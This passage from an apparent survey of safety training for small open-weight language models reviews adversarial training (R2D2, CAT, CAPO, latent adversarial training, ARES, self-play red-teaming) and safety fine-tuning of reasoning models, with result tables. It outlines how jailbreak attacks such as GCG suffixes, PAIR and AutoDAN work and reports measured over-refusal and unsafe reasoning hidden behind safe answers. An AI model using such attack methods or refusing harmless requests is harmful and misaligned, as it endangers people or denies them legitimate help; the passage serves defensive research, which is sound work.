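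A small team is unlikely to see losses this large, because the model had been trained on unusually little text. When Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment on a checkpoint trained on about 4 trillion tokens, the web copy still refused 99.7 per cent of AdvBench requests and 84.7 per cent of the unsafe XSTest prompts after DPO. The benefit of the safety text also shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5. The 500 million tokens had made up about 1 per cent of the earlier model's training but only 0.0125 per cent of this one's. Reaching 1 per cent again would take about 40 billion tokens, far more than most small teams can afford.

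After DPO, the safety copy also refused more of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset than the web copy did, and it scored 0.9 points lower on average across four capability tests. Lu and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and a trained classifier agreed with the counts on 97 to 99 per cent of answers. The same classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. This may be because a 1-billion-parameter model can't provide much dangerous information even when it stops refusing.

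### Testing after every stage

Lu and colleagues' copies looked interchangeable after SFT but behaved differently after the next stage, so a good result at one checkpoint is poor evidence about the following one. Testing only the finished model misses changes at earlier stages. It would have shown that the final Olmo 3 Instruct model scored 9.8 per cent on AILuminate, a large improvement on the base model, but not that an earlier checkpoint had scored 4.8 per cent. Developers need to measure safety after every stage, including those not aimed at safety.

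Testing a checkpoint takes little compute. Answering each of the audit's 1,636 prompts once, with the 1,024-token limit that Latif and colleagues set for the Instruct models, generates at most 1.7 million tokens. The number of prompts matters more than the compute, because the changes are small. By the usual formula for two independent samples, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 9 per cent requires about 630 prompts per checkpoint. A rise from 3.0 to 5.3 per cent, as on SORRY-Bench, requires nearly 1,200. Using the same prompts before and after a stage and comparing the answers in pairs usually reduces these numbers.

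The test should include harmless prompts that look dangerous, since a lower refusal rate can be an improvement. It should also include borderline harmful requests, where Lu and colleagues found the largest losses. For some prompts, the test should sample several answers, which can reveal a shift before the most likely answer changes.

If safety has fallen, returning to the SFT checkpoint is rarely a good option. The 32B Instruct model scored 74.4 on the MATH benchmark after SFT and 93.4 at the end, so a team that went back would lose most of what the later stages were meant to add. It would make more sense to check which answers the preference pairs reward on safety prompts and repeat the DPO stage, which was the cheapest of Olmo's three. The team could also add safety prompts to the reinforcement learning stage, since Olmo's version had no category for them. Lu and colleagues' order experiment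 gives some reason to put safety data last, but it varied the order only within pretraining, so a team would have to test this on its own model.

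## Continuous adversarial training and ARES: cheaper training against attacks

Apart from Self-MOA, the methods described so far train on prompts that the developers fixed in advance. Searching for new attacks during training used to be too slow for most teams, and several methods published since 2024 try to reduce the computation it needs.

### Why searching for attack text is slow

Mazeika and colleagues published R2D2 in 2024 with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests and standard attacks that many later papers use. R2D2 was the first adversarial training method to make a chat model clearly more robust to several kinds of attack. During training, it used GCG to search for token strings that would make the current model comply with harmful requests, and trained the model to refuse despite those strings.

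The search is slow because text can't change gradually. A string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about $10^{45}$ possible values. The model's gradients indicate only roughly which tokens to swap, so GCG has to run the model on hundreds of candidates to find a good one. For each example, R2D2 ran only five rounds of this search and still needed 2,570 passes through the network.

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues timed one R2D2 update of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model at 1,568 seconds on an A100 GPU. At that speed, R2D2's 2,000 updates would take 36 days. A small team might manage one such run, but it would need more to try different settings.

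### Perturbing the embeddings

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Xhonneux and colleagues' method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), changes these numbers instead of the tokens. Numbers can change by small amounts, so the gradient is a much better guide. For a harmful request $x$ and a harmful answer $\hat y$, the search repeats

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log \pi_\theta(\hat y \mid x + \delta^{(t)})\big),$$

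where $\delta$ is the change to the embeddings and $\alpha$ the step size. The change to each token has to stay below a limit $\epsilon$, which was between 5 and 30 per cent of the size of an average embedding. The search takes ten steps, or 20 passes through the network.

The altered embeddings usually don't correspond to any real words, so no user could type them. A model that resists them may not resist attacks in ordinary text, so it has to be tested against those too.

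CAT then trains the model on the altered request with the loss

$$-\tfrac12\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) \;+\; \tfrac12\log \pi_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x').$$

The first term makes a safe answer $y$ more likely, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The safe answer is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The third term is ordinary SFT on a harmless conversation $(x', y')$. Training uses seven harmless conversations for every harmful request. R2D2 uses the same three kinds of term, so the methods differ mainly in how they search for attacks.

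The second term can keep falling because a log-probability has no lower limit. In early experiments it dominated training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a cut-off beyond which the term has almost no effect.

Their second method, CAPO, solves this problem with a different loss and needs no harmless conversations. It builds on identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO, and minimises

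$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\hat y \mid x)}.$$

The quantity $h$ is the difference between log-ratios from the DPO loss, except that the attack applies only to the model in training. Suppose the reference model assigns log-probabilities of −20 to a refusal and −24 to the harmful answer. Under attack, the model in training assigns them −22 and −21, so $h = -2 - 3 = -5$. With $\beta = 0.25$, the target for $h$ is 2 and the loss is 49. If training changes the values under attack to −19.5 and −25.5, $h$ is 2 and the loss is zero. Raising $h$ further would increase the loss again, so training doesn't keep making the harmful answer less likely.

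Xhonneux and colleagues tested five models with LoRA and 4-bit weights. They attacked each model with GCG, with AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts using a genetic algorithm, and with PAIR, which uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. Because these attacks take a lot of compute, they used only 40 HarmBench requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The last two columns give the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered and its score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test.

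| Model | Training | GCG, ASR (%) | AutoDAN, ASR (%) | PAIR, ASR (%) | Harmless answered (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | None | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 100 | 5.76 |
| | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 | 4.64 |
| | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 100 | 4.58 |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | None | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 | 8.14 |
| | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 | 7.39 |
| | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 7.53 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 | 6.74 |
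| | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 | 5.81 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 42.5 | 10 | 0 | 97.5 | 6.27 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 6.04 |
| Zephyr 7B | None | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 100 | 7.28 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 99 | 5.51 |
| | R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 | 5.74 |

The paper labels the second Zephyr row as CAPO, but the capability scores in that row match CAT's in the main chart. The text also gives R2D2's attack success rate under PAIR as 40 per cent, while the table and chart show 60.

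Both methods greatly reduced the success of GCG and AutoDAN, so resistance to altered embeddings carries over to some attacks in real text. MMLU scores fell by less than 4 points, but conversational ability declined more, with MT-Bench scores dropping by as much as 1.8. The chart also includes CAPO versions of Mistral and Zephyr, which cut PAIR's ASR to 7.5 and 0 per cent but answered only 64 and 72.5 per cent of the harmless requests.

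The gains come from the search for attacks. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO on Gemma without attacks, GCG's ASR fell by 2.5 points, or one request, compared with 52.5 points with attacks. Replacing the search's ten steps with one larger step worked about as well, lowering GCG's ASR by 62.5 points with a slightly larger loss on MMLU.

Over a whole training run, R2D2 needs 165.6 million passes through the network and CAPO needs 552,960, which gives the claimed 299-fold saving. CAT needs only 234,000, a 708-fold saving, because most of its data are harmless conversations that need no search for an attack. These counts treat forward and backward passes alike, but a backward pass takes about twice the compute. Backward passes make up half of CAPO's total and less than 1 per cent of R2D2's, so CAPO's saving in compute is closer to 200-fold. At the 3.2 seconds per update that Xhonneux and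 colleagues measured, a full run would take 19 minutes with CAPO and 42 with CAT.

Neither CAT nor CAPO protects a model from someone who runs the weights and changes the embeddings without limit. That attack broke every model tested. Both methods are more useful for a hosted service, where attackers can only send text.

### Over-refusal that the usual tests miss

A chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's turn from the model's. Safety tests normally include the template, while capability tests such as MMLU normally leave it out. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this difference hides over-refusal.

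Without the chat template, the R2D2 model scored 61.7 on MMLU, slightly better than the original Zephyr. With the template, it refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions and more than half of 40 harmless requests, which included "Tell me a story". The standard tests had measured the model's safety with the template but its usefulness without it, even though chat users always get the template.

The harmful requests in the training data are mostly commands, and the model seems to have learned to refuse commands. It would answer a harmless request it had refused as a command if the user rephrased it as a polite question. Wording also affected its responses to harmful requests, but its ASR on politely phrased HarmBench requests was still only 12.5 per cent, compared with 52.5 per cent for the original Zephyr.

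CAT has a milder form of the problem. The CAT version of Zephyr answered nearly all the harmless requests but refused 217 of the MMLU questions, or about 4 per cent. The harmless requests were easy, since nearly all were about subjects such as baking or football. They can identify a model that refuses everything, but they don't replace XSTest or OR-Bench, which include harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

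### Changing the activations inside the network

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the same kind of search to activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. The idea is that deeper layers represent meaning more abstractly, so a small change there might stand for many different wordings of an attack. The first version, by Casper and colleagues, looked for whatever change most increased the loss. A later version by Sheshadri and colleagues searches for changes that produce a particular harmful answer, as CAT does. (Other methods perturb the weights, to prepare a model for harmful fine-tuning.)

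Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, also work on activations but involve no search. The developer runs harmful and harmless text through both the model in training and a frozen copy of it. The loss pushes the model's activations in a direction unrelated to the copy's on harmful text and keeps them the same as the copy's on harmless text. If the model starts to write a harmful answer, its activations should become useless for continuing it. This could help with shallow refusals, because it doesn't depend on how the answer begins.

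When later testers designed attacks for such defences in particular, many of them proved much weaker than their first results had suggested.

In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) applied LAT without any harmful examples. They used 66 statements about personality, training the model to agree with 45, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with 21 that express malice, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. The method searches for activation changes that would reverse the model's answer and trains the model to keep its answer despite them. Training took 5 to 10 minutes, compared with 45 to 90 for LAT on about 150,000 examples.

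The table shows their results on two models that already had safety training. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and the last column is a score on harmless requests.

| Model | Training | GCG, ASR (%) | PAIR, ASR (%) | GSM8K (%) | Harmless requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 27 | 25 | 75.4 | 99 |
| | LAT | 0 | 2 | 45.8 | 92 |
| | CAT | 1 | 26 | 67.7 | 92 |
| | Personality | 0 | 3 | 73.7 | 99 |
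| Llama 2 7B | None | 40 | 15 | 24.4 | 78 |
| | LAT | 0 | 0 | 7.7 | 13 |
| | CAT | 16 | 37 | 22.4 | 67 |
| | Personality | 34 | 11 | 24.3 | 79 |

The Llama 3 results look remarkable for ten minutes of training. The content of the statements also seems to matter, because reversing the target answers removed most of the benefit, leaving GCG's ASR at 20 per cent. But the personality-trained model refused 97.3 per cent of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset. Le and colleagues describe this as better calibrated than LAT, which refused 99.6 per cent, but either model is practically useless for such requests. They don't report the original model's refusal rate, so it isn't clear how much of the over-refusal the training caused.

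The method may mainly have strengthened refusals that Llama 3 had already learned. That would explain how it can work without harmful examples and why the model refuses anything that looks dangerous. It made little difference on Llama 2. A base model has no such refusals to strengthen, and Le and colleagues didn't test one.

### ARES: repairing the reward model first

Attacks on embeddings or activations take little compute, but they aren't readable text, so a judge can't tell whether an altered vector still represents a harmful request. The developer therefore has to decide the right answer in advance. In reinforcement learning, the attacks can be prompts in ordinary language, which lets a judge or reward model score the answers. The training can also include harmless prompts that resemble attacks. This approach requires much more sampling and depends on accurate scoring.

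*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, April 2026) addresses the case where the reward model is wrong. If the reward model fails to recognise a harmful answer, as Meta's often did, and scores it highly, reinforcement learning will teach the language model to produce more such answers, however good the attacks are.

ARES has two phases. In the first, an 8-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed writes disguised harmful prompts, each with an example of a harmful answer and a safe one. A safety classifier discards prompts that aren't really harmful. The target model, Qwen3 1.7B, answers each remaining prompt, and a judge model rates the answer from 0 (safe) to 5. The reward model scores the answers as well. What happens next depends on which of the two models failed:

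- If only the target model failed, the prompt goes into its reinforcement learning data.
- If only the reward model failed, by scoring the harmful example too highly, the safe and harmful examples become a preference pair for retraining it.
- If the target model gave a harmful answer and the reward model scored it highly, the prompt goes into the reinforcement learning data and the answers into the reward model's data.

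The prompt writer selects the components of each prompt at random for the first 500 rounds, then favours those that have already exposed failures. When selection was random throughout, the final model was safe on 88 per cent of HarmBench prompts instead of 95 per cent.

The second phase first retrains the reward model on the collected pairs, then uses it to train the target model with a variant of GRPO. Both steps mix in general helpfulness data and FalseReject, a dataset for reducing over-refusal.

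Liang and colleagues first trained Qwen3 on helpfulness data. Starting from that checkpoint, they compared ARES, which collected 4,000 failures, with the same two-step training on about 10,800 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Test | Original Qwen3 (%) | Helpfulness training (%) | With PKU-SafeRLHF (%) | With ARES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, safe answers | 66 | 75 | 88 | 95 |
| StrongREJECT, safe answers | 76 | 79 | 94 | 97 |
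| PKU-SafeRLHF, safe answers | 69 | 74 | 82 | 96 |
| XSTest, harmless prompts refused | 11 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| MMLU | 57 | 48 | 61 | 56 |
| GSM8K | 82 | 80 | 77 | 82 |

ARES made the model much safer without making it refuse more harmless prompts than the original did. Capability stayed about the same as the original model's, since the 8-point gain on MMLU that Liang and colleagues report only reverses the loss from the helpfulness training. The safety scores count only answers that the judge rated 0, a rating it was told to give only for a complete refusal. Three people checked 100 of the judge's labels from the first phase and agreed with nearly all of them.

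The experiments suggest that repairing the reward model matters, although they don't isolate its effect. When Liang and colleagues repaired only the target model, using 3,000 ARES prompts and the original reward model, 86 per cent of its HarmBench answers were safe. When they repaired both models, using only 2,000 samples, 91 per cent were safe. On a separate benchmark for reward models, the repair raised accuracy on a difficult set of harmful prompts from 78.7 to 94.8 per cent.

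Leaving out FalseReject raised StrongREJECT safety from 97 to 99 per cent, but it also raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 10 to 19 per cent. The low over-refusal rate therefore depends on the harmless data as well as the attacks, which fits what Gupta and colleagues found for SFT.

One run took about 13 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and finding failures took nine of those hours. At \$2 per GPU-hour, the 104 GPU-hours would cost about \$200. That is a lot for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but the whole process uses open-weight models and needs no new human labels for training.

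### One model as attacker and defender

ARES collects its attacks before it retrains the target, so the attacks don't adapt during retraining. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, which trains attacker and defender together, with a single model playing both roles.

Each round starts with a plain prompt, which is harmful half the time. The model first acts as the attacker, rewriting a harmful prompt to hide its purpose or a harmless one to make it look suspicious. It then acts as the defender and answers the rewritten prompt. It reasons before rewriting and before answering, and neither role sees the other's reasoning. A judge model, WildGuard, then labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.

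The defender earns one reward for a harmless answer and another for correctly deciding whether to refuse. If each is worth 1 point for success and −1 for failure, refusing a harmful prompt earns 2, as does helping with a harmless one. Refusing a harmless prompt earns 0, and giving a harmful answer to a harmful prompt earns −2. The attacker gets the opposite score. It also earns a reward for preserving the original prompt's intent, since it could otherwise win by replacing the request with a different one.

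Liu and colleagues prove that if this kind of game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender answers every prompt safely. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always scores zero. If an unsafe answer to some prompt scored below zero, the attacker would use that prompt, and the defender could then raise its score by refusing. The guarantee covers only what the judge labels safe, and real training is unlikely to reach the equilibrium.

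They trained five models and added SFT on the original models' own answers to preserve conversation quality. The table shows two of the five models, and its first three rows are jailbreak tests.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after | Qwen2.5 14B, before | Qwen2.5 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, ASR (%) | 23.7 | 9.4 | 16.9 | 8.0 |
| WildJailbreak, ASR (%) | 67.5 | 21.4 | 74.2 | 37.2 |
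| DAN, ASR (%) | 54.0 | 23.9 | 21.7 | 10.6 |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts not answered (%) | 1.6 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts not answered (%) | 7.6 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | 24.7 | 21.4 | 36.9 | 38.1 |

The abstract's "up to 95%" improvement refers to plain harmful prompts, where Llama's attack success rate (ASR) started at only 6.3 per cent. On jailbreaks, self-play typically cut the ASR by about half, with very little increase in over-refusal. For a copy of Llama with its refusals removed, self-play cut the ASR on WildGuardTest from 47.8 to 13.8 per cent, though the model then failed to answer 19 per cent of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts.

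Part of the benefit comes from reinforcement learning rather than self-play. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen 14B against a fixed set of attacks, with the same added SFT. Its ASR on WildJailbreak was 50.5 per cent, compared with 37.2 per cent for self-play. On WildGuardTest, the rates were 12.2 per cent with fixed attacks and 8.0 per cent with self-play. The two methods did equally well on DAN. Both took about three and a half hours to train Llama 8B.

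Training the defender alongside the attacker also kept the attacks varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3 per cent of its attempts, whereas in self-play no tactic exceeded 30 per cent.

### Attacks that the training did not include

CAT generalises well to GCG but badly to PAIR. In the original tests, PAIR still succeeded 40 per cent of the time against the CAT version of Phi and 77.5 per cent of the time against the CAT version of Mistral. When Le and colleagues tested CAT on Llama 2, PAIR's ASR rose from 15 to 37 per cent. The limit on the perturbation may be the reason, since CAT prepares the model for small changes around the original wording and PAIR replaces the wording altogether. CAPO did better against PAIR, but its ASRs come only from its developers' own tests, which used 40 requests.

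LAT resisted both kinds of attack in Le and colleagues' tests, but probably by refusing too much. When Liu and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmless XSTest prompts the model answered fell from 92.4 to 0.4 per cent. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share fell from 94.8 to 55.2 per cent. Circuit breakers preserved Qwen's usefulness but reduced its ASR on WildGuardTest only from 30.3 to 29.7 per cent. Both groups had developed competing methods and may have put less effort into tuning the older ones. Even so, a team should measure over-refusal before adopting LAT.

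Self-play has better evidence on new attacks, because Liu and colleagues ran three automated attacks against the trained Qwen models and scored them with judges not used in training. On the 14B model, PAIR's ASR fell from 21.8 to 10.8 per cent and AutoDAN's from 17.0 to 10.5. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns, still succeeded 66 per cent of the time, down from 76, perhaps because the training game lasts a single turn.

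Liang and colleagues ran ARES's search again on the repaired model, and the share of attempts that exposed a failure fell from 63.5 to 4.3 per cent. The repair worked, but the second search drew on the same ingredients as the first, so the drop is weak evidence of resistance to other attacks. ARES also isn't designed to stop suffixes like GCG's, and it covers only single-turn text. CAPO and ARES therefore seem to have complementary strengths, and a team could try adding a short round of CAPO after ARES, checking over-refusal each time. None of these papers tested the combination.

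Larger models may generalise somewhat better. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as detecting spam. Larger models were not reliably more robust without adversarial training. When adversarially trained, they needed fewer attacked examples than small models to reach the same robustness, but more compute. A small team that pays for GPU time may therefore do better with a small model, while a team whose attack examples come from human red teamers would get more from each example with a large one.

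Howe and colleagues trained the classifiers against GCG suffixes, then tested them with the adversarial tokens elsewhere in the prompt. When the tokens came just before the end of the prompt, the larger models kept most of their robustness and the smaller ones lost much of theirs. No model reliably resisted tokens placed at the start. Training against GCG did protect models of every size from BEAST, a weaker suffix attack.

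They also compared how much compute attackers and defenders need. At every model size, when the compute for adversarial training doubled, the attacker could keep the same success rate with less than double the compute. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think it could eventually reverse. The adversarial training covered only classifiers, so chat models may behave differently. But if the pattern holds for them, more adversarial training alone won't keep a small open-weight model safe from a determined attacker, who can use their own hardware to search for attacks for as long as they like.

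## Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 distillations: SFT against reinforcement learning

A reasoning model writes out its working before answering. Olmo 3's Think branch was less safe than its Instruct branch, but the two were trained on different data, so reasoning was only one possible cause. Researchers have tested this more directly on two other open-weight families. Alibaba's Qwen3 can answer with or without reasoning first. The DeepSeek-R1 distillations are Qwen and Llama models trained on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Newer models outperform both families, but much of the research on SFT and reinforcement learning for the safety of reasoning models uses them.

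### Unsafe reasoning behind a safe answer

A reasoning model can work out how to do something harmful and then decline to help, and a test that checks only the final answer misses the harmful reasoning. The provider of a closed model can hide the reasoning, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read it, and software built on the model may pass it to other programs.

Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Answers*, measured how often a model's reasoning and answer differ in safety. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-7B the harmful requests in StrongREJECT and had GPT-4o judge the reasoning and the answer separately. Both were unsafe in 52.1 per cent of responses. In another 25.2 per cent, the reasoning was unsafe and the answer safe. Only 1.3 per cent had safe reasoning and an unsafe answer. The unsafe rate is 53.4 per cent if only answers count and 78.6 per cent if unsafe reasoning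 counts too. On another set of harmful requests, JBB-Behaviors, 15.0 per cent of responses had unsafe reasoning and a safe answer.

These rates are approximate because automatic judges are less accurate on reasoning than on answers. Yun and colleagues compared six judges with labels from five people on 100 responses from the Llama 8B distillation, and all six did worse on the reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90 per cent on answers to 85 per cent on reasoning, Llama Guard 3's from 86 to 80, and that of HarmBench's classifier from 87 to 63. A team that trains on a judge's labels for reasoning will therefore train on more mistakes than if it used the judge's labels for answers.

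Yun and colleagues propose a variant of DPO that treats a response's reasoning and its answer separately. The model writes five responses to each prompt, and a judge scores both parts of each response from 1 to 5. Training favours the safer reasoning and the safer answers. An extra term scores each whole response by its worse part, so a polite refusal can't make up for dangerous reasoning.

### Turning Qwen3's reasoning on and off

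Qwen3's thinking mode can be switched on or off, so researchers can compare the two modes without changing the weights. Latif and colleagues did this at four model sizes in the same audit that covered Olmo 3. The table gives the share of final answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 judged unsafe.

| Qwen3 size | Thinking off (%) | Thinking on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1 | 52.8 |
| 1.7B | 31.7 | 40.8 |
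| 4B | 16.4 | 18.9 |
| 8B | 18.3 | 20.0 |

Thinking raised the rate at every size, but the difference for the 8B model was not quite significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.0535). The 4B and 8B models used 4-bit weights and the two smaller models used 16-bit weights, so comparisons between sizes are less reliable than those within a size.

When Latif and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either its reasoning or its answer was unsafe, thinking raised the rate of unsafe responses by 5.2 to 13.4 percentage points. Part of this increase is automatic, since there is no reasoning to judge when thinking is off. However, the judge received only the first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters of longer texts, so it may have missed harmful material in the middle of long reasoning.

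*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) found a difference in the same direction on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions. A reward model scores the answers from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. In the deception category, Qwen3-8B scored 0.90 with thinking off and 0.71 with it on.

These comparisons show the effect of letting a finished model reason before answering, but not the effect of reasoning training, because the same training produced both modes. Turning thinking off is a poor defence. When Latif and colleagues reworded harmful requests in 20 styles, the most effective style for each model size got Qwen3 to comply at least 92.6 per cent of the time with thinking off and at least 97.9 per cent with it on. A team that wants to keep the reasoning has to make it safer through training.

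### SFT on safe reasoning

The cheapest approach extends the small sets of refusals from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* by adding reasoning about whether to help between each harmful request and its safe answer. STAR-1 (Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 such examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Latif and colleagues quote its published result that the average safety rate of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on four safety tests rose from 45.4 to 93.3 per cent.

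Other datasets have been much less successful. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on SafeChain, a larger set of safety examples with long reasoning, and the model's AttaQ score stayed at 0.37, compared with 0.76 after fine-tuning on STAR-1. On Qwen3-8B, SafeChain lowered the score from 0.73 to 0.49. Jia and colleagues suspect that SafeChain's examples are less strictly filtered.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, explain more specifically why safe-looking examples can fail. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates and collected DeepSeek-R1's responses. They removed the unsafe responses using ReasoningShield, a classifier built for reasoning models, then fine-tuned four models on 1,000 of the remaining responses plus 100 answers to harmless questions.

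This helped less than expected. PAIR had succeeded 66 per cent of the time against R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and still succeeded 54 per cent of the time after training. Zhang and colleagues read the training data and found five faults in the reasoning:

- It never recognises that the request is harmful.
- It hesitates over whether to grant the harmful request itself.
- It rejects the harmful request but hesitates over the harmless-looking framing, such as a role the jailbreak asks the model to play.
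- It adds harmful details while explaining the danger.
- It reaches one conclusion, and the answer does the opposite.

Filtering reduced most of these faults, but the share of examples that hesitated over the framing doubled from 33 to 66 per cent. Such reasoning contains nothing harmful, so a safety classifier would not flag it, but it teaches the model to consider going along with a jailbreak. In a test with 250 examples per run, removing all the other faults did not lower the attack success rate. When Zhang and colleagues also removed the hesitation, the rate fell from 45 to 21 per cent.

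Only 6.6 per cent of the raw responses had none of the five faults, so discarding the faulty ones would lose most of the data. Zhang and colleagues instead changed DeepSeek-R1's instructions, telling it to refuse a harmful request at once and not to look for other ways to fulfil it, even in fiction. They also tried short reasoning from GPT-4o, a checklist of eight harm categories, and a fixed refusal with no reasoning. In the table, ASR is the average over plain requests and two kinds of jailbreak. Reasoning is the average score on two mathematics tests and one coding test.

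| Safety examples | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: ASR (%) | Harmless refused (%) | Reasoning (%) | Qwen3-14B: ASR (%) | Harmless refused (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 0.8 | 58.4 | 60.0 | 2.7 | 80.0 |
| R1, default prompt | 38.0 | 2.7 | 58.8 | 58.0 | 2.7 | 79.1 |
| R1, improved prompt | 6.7 | 6.7 | 58.9 | 6.7 | 10.7 | 76.6 |
| Short reasoning | 7.3 | 12.0 | 59.7 | 12.7 | 6.0 | 77.0 |
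| Checklist | 4.0 | 10.7 | 57.4 | 2.7 | 14.7 | 79.0 |
| Refusal, no reasoning | 63.3 | 10.0 | 58.4 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 66.8 |

Training on short reasoning or the checklist worked about as well as training on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning. Deciding whether to refuse evidently takes much less reasoning than solving a math problem, and shorter examples are cheaper to generate and train on.

The effects of the fixed refusals varied widely between models. They made the 7B distillation no safer. They made Qwen3-14B very safe but cut its coding score from 63.9 to 25.9 per cent, and the 32B distillation's score on a mathematics test fell from 92.2 to 52.2. These losses are a severe form of the safety tax, a term Huang and colleagues popularised in a 2025 paper on reasoning models. Safety training can do more harm to such models because much of their value lies in long reasoning. The better datasets also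 weakened reasoning in some models. With the improved prompt, the average reasoning score fell by 3.4 points on Qwen3-14B and by 5.3 on the Llama 8B distillation, so Zhang and colleagues' description of reasoning as largely unaffected is too generous.

They also varied the training data for the 7B model. Increasing the safety examples from 100 to 1,000 lowered the ASR substantially, and they judged 1,000 to be enough. With the 100 harmless examples included, the ASR was 4.0 to 7.3 per cent and over-refusal was 6.7 to 12.0 per cent. Without them, the ASR fell to between 1.3 and 2.0 per cent, but over-refusal rose to as much as 54.7 per cent. Gupta and colleagues found much the same trade-off in ordinary chat models. Both the harmless training questions and the over-refusal test came from XSTest, so the harmless examples may reduce over-refusal less on other prompts. The safety test had only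 50 questions.

### The case for reinforcement learning

SFT trains a model on another model's reasoning, which may not suit it. Jia and colleagues found that training on STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score of the Qwen 7B distillation by 0.39 but that of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny Preview by only 0.02. Granite started with a higher score and so had less room to improve, but the distillation had the higher score after training. The distillation had already learned from DeepSeek-R1, which also wrote STAR-1's examples. Granite, which had not learned from DeepSeek-R1, assigned those examples a lower probability.

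Reinforcement learning trains the student on its own reasoning. To compare the two methods, Jia and colleagues took the prompts from STAR-1, discarded the answers, and had an open reward model score the student's responses. They trained with REINFORCE++, a relative of PPO without the value network. In the table below, AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that would break regulations or company policies. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition.

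| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA Diamond (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 46.3 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 74.2 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 74.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 75.2 |

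Reinforcement learning was safer than SFT on both tests and both models, but usually by only a few hundredths. Switching datasets from SafeChain to STAR-1 made a far larger difference than switching from SFT to reinforcement learning. The safety tax also depended on the dataset. SFT on SafeChain or a third dataset lowered most reasoning scores, but SFT on STAR-1 mostly didn't.

Jia and colleagues also did not test for over-refusal. AIR-Bench gives higher scores for more refusals, so the score of the model trained with reinforcement learning may partly reflect greater caution in general. They say they did not test targeted attacks either.

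Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind SafeDPO, addressed both gaps in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. Their recipe, TARS, starts from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, so it teaches a model to reason about safety instead of making an existing reasoning model safer.

1. The model first goes through light SFT on about 3,600 responses from DeepSeek-R1 to 1,000 harmful prompts. The responses don't all have to be safe, because this stage only teaches the model how to reason.
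2. The developer collects 2,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The harmful ones include attacks found against the model from the first step. The others are ordinary requests and harmless prompts that sound dangerous.
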